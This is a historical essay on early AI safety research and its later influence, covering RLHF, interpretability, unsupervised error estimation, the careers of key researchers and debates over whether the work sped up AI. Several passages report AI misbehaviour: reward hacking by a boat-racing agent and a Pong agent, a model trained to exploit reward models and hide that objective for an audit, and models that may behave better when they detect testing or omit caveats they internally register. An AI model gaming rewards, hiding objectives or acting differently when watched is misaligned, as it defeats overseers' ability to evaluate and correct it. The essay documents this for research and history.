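In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained how he came to write the agenda. At Baidu he had seen speech recognisers do very well on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents and terribly on noisy or accented speech. At Google he saw the reaction when the company's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which was starting to be used to control physical equipment, including the power supply of Google's data centres.

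He found research on such failures scattered among largely unrelated fields, and much of it predated the recent progress in neural networks. He also knew the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and found it thought-provoking, but he believed that ML researchers should, for the time being, study systems that existed or might exist within a few years. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between these two bodies of work.

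Amodei debated with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in ML, so engineering experience cannot have been the only source of his interest in AI safety. But it does explain his examples, which would have seemed familiar to colleagues who disliked talk of superintelligence. Andrew Ng, who led research at Baidu while Amodei was there, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

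Amodei made a more general argument in July 2017, which the interviewer summarised in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). An intelligent system predicts what will happen, acts on its predictions and pursues goals. Researchers had made great progress on prediction and action, mostly in tasks with simple goals, such as winning at Go. Amodei worried that someone might build general AI before the field had much practice at specifying complicated goals. He wanted researchers to get that practice on existing systems, where they could test whether their methods worked.

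Amodei thought safety research should be worth doing as ML research even if one ignored the long-term risk. The interviewer asked why anyone would need altruistic reasons to do it, since companies also want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that companies will do too little of it because the work is difficult and its benefits are mostly long-term. He added that the field had many more promising ideas than researchers, so which ideas were pursued depended heavily on what individuals found interesting.

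This is a good argument for studying failures that already occur in weak systems. It is less convincing for Yudkowsky's smile-producing machine, which behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something else. Experiments on weak systems could give researchers practice in specifying goals but could not directly test whether a goal that works in a weak system still works in a strong one.

### Steinhardt's essay

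Steinhardt had made a similar case a year before "Concrete Problems", in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He concluded that AI deserves as much care as a bridge and, tentatively, that it deserves more.

He argued that ML systems fell short even of ordinary engineering standards. Nobody could easily tell how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters reached its decisions, or change one part of it without affecting the rest. Models were also fragile. One program for recognising names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on one collection of documents and 58 per cent on another that looked similar. Researchers knew few useful conditions under which a model trained in one setting would work in another.

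In considering what might justify extra precautions, Steinhardt counted only dangers that could affect a large share of the world's population. He listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, reliance on systems that nobody understands, and a powerful AI with too narrow a goal, which was MIRI's main concern. Each seemed unlikely to him but not implausible, and he thought the total risk might be large.

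Steinhardt's reason for taking it seriously was close to Yudkowsky's argument of October 2013 that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong values. He restated this as a machine learning problem. People often act badly or misunderstand what they want, so their behaviour is poor training data for a system meant to learn their values. He therefore recommended research on learning from indirect evidence, along with work on transparency, software verification, value learning and forecasting the risks.

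### Estimating errors without labels

The following year, Steinhardt worked on one of the problems from his essay, that nobody knows how well a model will do in a new setting. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate a model's average error on new data without knowing any of the right answers. "Risk" in the title is the technical term for that average error and does not refer to catastrophe.

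The method relies on the three-view assumption, which is that each input can be split into three parts that are independent of one another once the correct label is known. Suppose three classifiers each look at a different part of an image and decide whether it shows a 0 or a 1. If they usually agree, they are probably right, since independent mistakes would rarely coincide.

A simple case shows why three parts are enough. Let $a_i$ be the chance that classifier $i$ is right, whichever digit it sees, and let $c_i = 2a_i - 1$. Classifiers 1 and 2 then agree with probability

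$$\frac{1 + c_1c_2}{2},$$

so anyone can work out $c_1c_2$ by counting how often they agree. The other two pairs give $c_1c_3$ and $c_2c_3$, and therefore

$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}}.$$

If classifiers 1 and 2 agree 74 per cent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 per cent, then the products $c_1c_2$, $c_1c_3$ and $c_2c_3$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So $c_1$ is 0.8, and the first classifier is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 per cent for the second and third. With only two classifiers there would be one equation and two unknowns.

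Classifiers that were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as classifiers that were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The method therefore cannot detect from unlabelled data whether the meanings of 0 and 1 have been swapped, and has to assume that the model's labels are broadly the right way round.

Statisticians had known since 1979 how to estimate a model's error from unlabelled data when answers were simply right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended this to error measures that account for the model's confidence, and to sequences of labels. They also used the estimate to retrain a model on unlabelled data. The data needed to estimate the error grew roughly as the cube of the number of possible labels but did not depend on the size of the model. Retraining needed much more data, typically in proportion to the model's number of parameters.

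They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they altered so that the assumption would hold. To make each image, they chose a digit, took three random pictures of it, and used every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images. Then they distorted the images by changing the brightness of the pixels according to their distance from the centre. They made the distortion stronger in stages and estimated the model's error at each stage from 10,000 unlabelled images, and the estimates were accurate throughout.

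Retraining gave less consistent results. The retrained model did worse than the original when the images were only slightly distorted, but far better when they were strongly distorted, nearly matching a model trained on labelled images of the same kind. When Steinhardt and Liang started from only 300 labelled images, the results were still generally good but varied more.

Real pictures do not have three independent parts. Fog, for example, would affect every part of a photograph, so three classifiers might make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the model look better than it was. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and left open whether the method would still work if the parts were somewhat dependent. The method also applies to a neural network only if separate networks process the three parts and the model adds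 up their outputs, which ordinary image networks do not do. The experiment did test distributional shift, but under conditions that Steinhardt and Liang had set up to suit the method.

### Pictures of what a network responds to

Olah worked on another fault on Steinhardt's list, which was that people could not see how a model reached its decisions. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) opened by observing that researchers understood surprisingly little about why some neural networks work and others don't. Olah was then an intern at Google, where the other two were software engineers.

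The early layers of an image network respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole things such as buildings. To find out what the network associates with a label, one can run the training procedure the other way round. In training, the picture is fixed and the program adjusts the network's weights. To make a visualisation, the program leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

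$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $s_c(x)$ is the network's score for the label $c$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program starts with random noise and calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the score for a label such as "banana". It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times.

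On its own, this tends to produce patterns that score highly but look like noise to a person. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they usually are in photographs, and recognisable objects appeared. In a variant that became famous as DeepDream, they started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer and strengthened whatever that layer detected in it, so that a cloud that looked a little like a bird became more like one with every step.

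The most useful picture for safety was of dumbbells. When the program looked for the image that best matched "dumbbell", it produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had apparently learned to treat the arm as part of the object, perhaps because its training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Its score on ordinary test photographs would not have revealed this if those photographs had arms in them too. This was a small, real example of a network learning a concept close to, but not the same as, the one its designers wanted, and a person discovered it by looking inside the network.

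The picture does not show how often the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. It also depends partly on the rule the researchers chose for neighbouring pixels. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explained that DeepDream showed what was "interesting to the network" as a whole, and that the team did not show until 2017 what individual neurons do.

Researchers did not have to be concerned about catastrophe to do this work. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues published similar research in the same month, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), and none of them is in the name-by-name count. Olah himself did not make transparency one of the five problems in 2016. Amodei mentioned it in his 2017 interview as an area that needed more research, along with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail.

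### Learning a goal from human comparisons

"Concrete Problems" called for experiments, but its authors had published few of them by the end of 2016. Steinhardt had experimented with altered digits, and in December OpenAI described a clear case of reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. The first large experiment on scalable oversight came in June 2017, just outside the period. It is included here because four of its six authors, Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, were already in the count for 2016.

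Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train an agent to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate. It would take far too long for a person to reward every action, since an RL agent may need thousands of hours of practice. They therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would like. Training went round a loop:

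1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and an ordinary RL method adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. The reward model learns from all the answers so far and supplies updated rewards to the agent.

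All three steps run at the same time. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

The gap in reward between two options predicts which one a person will prefer, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. A gap of 1 gives a 73 per cent probability that the person will prefer the option with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so that one careless click would not distort the rewards too much.

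To save human effort, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people mainly about clips for which the models' predictions differed. The method was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 for each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
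| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the true score |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused when the background changed |

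For the robotics tasks and the Atari games, the agent never received the true reward, and the researchers used it only to measure success. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to movements that usually lead to success. People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

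The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 artificial answers, the agent came close to ordinary RL in Pong and BeamRider, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched ordinary RL, even with artificial answers. With human answers, it failed to finish the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, however, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent beat one trained by the same RL method on the game's real score.

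The most interesting failure for safety occurred when Christiano and colleagues collected all the human feedback at the start of training, so the reward model was trained only on the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. This is the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems" had described, but with a learned reward instead of a handwritten one. Continuing to ask people about the agent's latest behaviour reduced the problem.

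We should be a little careful with the results that relied on human judges. Each comes from a single run, whereas the other results are averages of three or five runs. Contractors who knew nothing about the method judged most of the standard tasks, but the researchers judged two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours.

Training the agent on an Atari game took about a day and $25 of computing. People needed about five hours to give 5,000 answers, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Amodei and his colleagues had suggested in 2016 that a model could learn to predict a reward that the agent seldom saw, and this experiment showed that the idea worked when the reward came from people.

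Earlier researchers had already used learning from comparisons in much simpler tasks, where the agent had perhaps four ways to move and the researchers had specified by hand which features of its behaviour mattered. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep networks and a practical amount of human feedback. Michael Littman, who saw no value in work on long-term risk, also co-wrote a paper on learning from human feedback in 2017.

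In these tasks, a person could judge a clip in three to five seconds. "Concrete Problems" had also discussed work that might take someone hours to inspect, which the 2017 experiment did not test. Comparisons were also not enough for games in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it does anything worth rewarding. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations by expert players to handle such games, including Montezuma's Revenge.

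## Later methods and careers as evidence of influence

The early group's research on learning from human comparisons and on what happens inside neural networks is easy to trace into the AI systems of 2026. Other people did much of the later work in both areas, and some of the ideas were older than the group.

### Human comparisons in language models

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue a text, so it might answer a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, taught it to do what users asked in three steps:

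1. Forty contractors, who had passed a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons at once.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model.

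The second and third steps use the 2017 method, with written answers in place of video clips. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it could still miss a false premise in a question.

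Ouyang and colleagues credited the method to the 2017 experiments and to later work on summarising text. Three of the paper's 20 authors, John Schulman, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, were in the count for 2016. Leike led the team with Ryan Lowe. Schulman had led the development of the algorithm used in the third step, and of an earlier one that trained the simulated robots in 2017. Both are general RL methods that a researcher with no interest in safety could have wanted.

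The other 17 authors were new to this history, and the language model itself came mostly from people outside the early group. Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard language tests, a problem that had not arisen with Atari games. The 2022 team reduced this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They claimed only to have matched the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

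### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among the model's training methods, along with a variant in which an AI gives the feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer names RLHF. It refers instead to a constitution, which describes the values the model should have, but also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Anthropic therefore probably still trains on human comparisons, though outsiders can't tell how much they matter. OpenAI was using people's ratings as rewards in 2025, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

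Others have simplified the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gave to an answer $y$ before this training, and $\pi(y)$ the probability it gives now. DPO treats

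$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

as the reward, where $\beta$ is a constant, and puts it into the same formula for predicting preferences that the 2017 team used. With $\beta = 1$, a model that has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another predicts that people will prefer the first 80 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the model until such predictions fit people's choices. One of DPO's inventors, Stefano Ermon, had received an FLI grant in 2015, although the name-by-name count leaves him out.

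Some developers still prefer the older method of training with a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses one instead of DPO because it can score the language model's latest answers rather than a fixed collection. The recipe relies on a reward model that others had published and involved no new human judgments. Training can exploit the flaws of a fixed reward model, as the Pong agent showed in 2017. *Rufus-Air* also penalises long answers, presumably to stop the model from padding them for a higher score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses this kind of reward hacking and still cites the 2017 experiments.

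Human comparisons used to be the only important source of reward, but laboratories now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The early group's work on human feedback contributed little to this newer practice.

### From pictures to circuits

Chris Olah continued to study image networks at Google and then at OpenAI. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) credits two ideas to a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues. One is the circuit, a set of connected features that together perform a computation. In an image network, a unit that detects cars might combine units that detect windows above with units that detect wheels below. The other is universality, the question of whether the same features and circuits appear in different networks. This research now includes biologists' models of antibodies, which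 suggests that it has spread beyond AI safety.

Language models required new tools because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list of neuron activations $h$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero:

$$f = \max(0, W_1h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2f + b_2.$$

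Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active, by minimising

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent a single recognisable idea, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Hoagy Cunningham and four others applied the method to language models in 2023, and Olah's team at Anthropic published similar work that year. None of Cunningham's group is in the 2016 count, and neuroscientists had used the underlying mathematics in the 1990s.

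Others also changed what researchers mean by a circuit. According to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), researchers working on image networks mostly studied neurons and features, while those working on language models look for the smallest set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. To test a connection, they alter the signal along it and check whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have not yet settled on how to score these circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2024 paper whose title states that ways of scoring them "are not robust".

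AI companies now use these tools to test models before release. In its February card, Anthropic describes repeating some tests of Claude Opus 4.6 after suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, because a model might behave better when it detects a test. For Mythos 5.1, the company used a program that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and looked for places where these differed from what the model had written. In some cases the internal activity seemed to represent a caveat as important, but the model's answer omitted it. Most of the transcripts came from an early version, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. They are therefore better evidence that the program helps explain bad behaviour than that it can find unsuspected bad behaviour.

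Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Leike and Olah, combined the two lines of research in a 2025 paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), a robotics paper, cites both this audit and Olah's 2017 article on visualising features.

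### Ideas with little visible effect

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has had much less effect on products. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their method could be seen as a special case of it in which the human can only state preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues don't discuss it in their review of earlier work, and Anthropic doesn't mention it in either of its 2026 cards when describing how it trained its models. The usual reward model gives an answer one score. It doesn't track a set of possible human goals and use questions to choose between them, the feature that led the robot in the off-switch game to defer.

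Researchers were still using the idea in 2025, when a Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan used it to train an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft. The assistant had to infer what its partner wanted to build. The game is a much harder setting than paperclips and staples, but the work is still a research experiment.

There is even less evidence that safe interruptibility influenced later methods. It is meant for robots that might learn the wrong lesson from being stopped, whereas a chatbot usually learns nothing when a user stops an answer. It could matter more for agents that learn from long tasks in which people intervene. Later papers on shutdown are still mostly theoretical. Companies publish little about their training, so either idea may have influenced work that outsiders can't see.

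### Seven careers

| Person | After 2016 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Stayed at DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | Led research at OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Chief executive, Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google, then OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic | Head of interpretability research, Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Joined the Berkeley faculty; co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, in 2024 | Berkeley and Transluce |
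| Paul Christiano | Led work on human feedback at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, from 2024 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, then OpenAI from 2021; moved to Anthropic in 2024 | Co-leader of alignment research, Anthropic |
| David Krueger | Cambridge, then Montreal | Assistant professor, University of Montreal, and member of Mila |

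Mila confirms Krueger's post as of 2026 and describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through research and advocacy. Timelines Wiki records the founding of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. Most of the other details come from general knowledge of the field. The other positions, except Amodei's, are as of 2024 or 2025 and may have changed since. Christiano's is the most likely to have changed, because the government reorganised his institute in 2025.

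Four of the seven went on to senior posts at companies that build the most capable models. The other three have worked on safety in universities, nonprofits or government. METR began as a project of Christiano's centre. However, the seven are among the best-known members of the 2016 group, so the typical member had less influence than their careers suggest.

### Whether others would have produced the methods

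The 2017 team credited earlier researchers. Its algorithm followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012, and it asked people to compare short clips, much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues had proposed, also in 2012. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had been training agents on feedback from real people since 2009. The formula that turns rewards into predicted preferences dates from 1952. None of these researchers is in the name-by-name count. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes the 2017 work as making earlier preference-based methods compatible with deep RL.

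By 2019 several groups elsewhere had also used human feedback as a reward in translation or dialogue. Florian Böhm and colleagues in Darmstadt had trained a program to write summaries using a reward learned from human ratings. It therefore seems very likely that someone would eventually have applied the method to large language models.

The early group's main effect was probably to make this happen sooner. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most ML researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He had considered using only artificial feedback in the first experiment, until Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human answers would be more convincing. If his memory is right, the group may have brought the method forward by a year or two, a guess based on the work in Darmstadt and the commercial interest that followed GPT-3.

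A critic commenting on Christiano's 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that the gap was larger. The critic said that, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no laboratory focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The interval was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. DeepMind is a partial exception, since it trained a dialogue system called Sparrow on human preferences in 2022. But Sparrow's authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models.

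Christiano replied that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, an RL specialist, would have tried this method or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so his case doesn't show what a researcher unconcerned with safety would have done.

The early group matters less to the history of visualising networks. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others in Montreal had adjusted images to excite a chosen neuron in 2009, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues in Oxford did the same for the labels of a large image network in 2013. There is a better case that Olah influenced the work that followed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a field that often tried to explain a network's answers from outside, by estimating how much each input contributed or by displaying which words a language model attended to. With circuits,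 Olah tried to work out the computation itself. Other groups moved in that direction too, including David Bau's group, which located and edited facts inside language models. Without Olah, this research would probably exist but might be smaller, and companies might use it less before releasing a model.

### Whether the group sped up AI

Critics inside the AI safety community argue that its successes made AI more dangerous by bringing it sooner. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei helped build OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Timelines Wiki records that Open Philanthropy, which Amodei had advised, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It also calls ChatGPT a likely trigger of the "arms race" among AI companies in 2023.

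The critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought it had succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. In his view, a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

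This part of the dispute can be tested, and the InstructGPT experiments already bear on it. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and they apparently preferred it to a model trained only on written examples 73.4 per cent of the time. If each model has a quality score and preferences follow the 2017 formula, the gaps in score are

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 1.01.$$

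By this rough calculation, human comparisons account for nearly 60 per cent of the improvement over GPT-3, and imitation accounts for the rest. That share is larger than Christiano's "nearly as well" suggests, though contractors' preferences don't measure how many people would use or pay for a product.

Two other comparisons came up in the comments. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5's text-davinci-002 on examples that people had written or rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Commenters disagreed about how much better text-davinci-003 was, and the two models may also have differed in their other training data. The critic also pointed to the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but was guessing how Microsoft had trained it. OpenAI could settle much of the question by training one model both ways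 and giving each version to a random group of users.

Nobody can run such an experiment on the date of advanced AI. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a per cent. At 0.3 per cent, four years of work would bring progress forward by a little over four days. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano thought such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI. He also worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more.

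Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers made AI commercially useful sooner. Christiano answered that doing something earlier, and in a different way, can matter a great deal. He thought researchers needed to try simple methods on real systems before they could study how those methods fail. He accepted that RLHF can teach a model to avoid only what looks bad to people, but argued that this gave researchers realistic examples of the problem to work on. The 2025 audit supports him, since the model the teams investigated had learned to exploit reward models.

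His defence applies better to the method than to the companies. A further reply in the comments noted that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from mainstream language researchers at Google, and that Alec Radford developed generative pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. But people worried about AI had helped to found and fund OpenAI. Someone could test part of the charge by finding out which employees and investors joined DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic because of these founders, and where they would otherwise have gone. Even good answers would not show how other companies would have behaved without these competitors.

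Both sides can find support in Anthropic's September card. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain how its models would behave. It published the new estimate with the results of examining the model's internals, and then released the model anyway.
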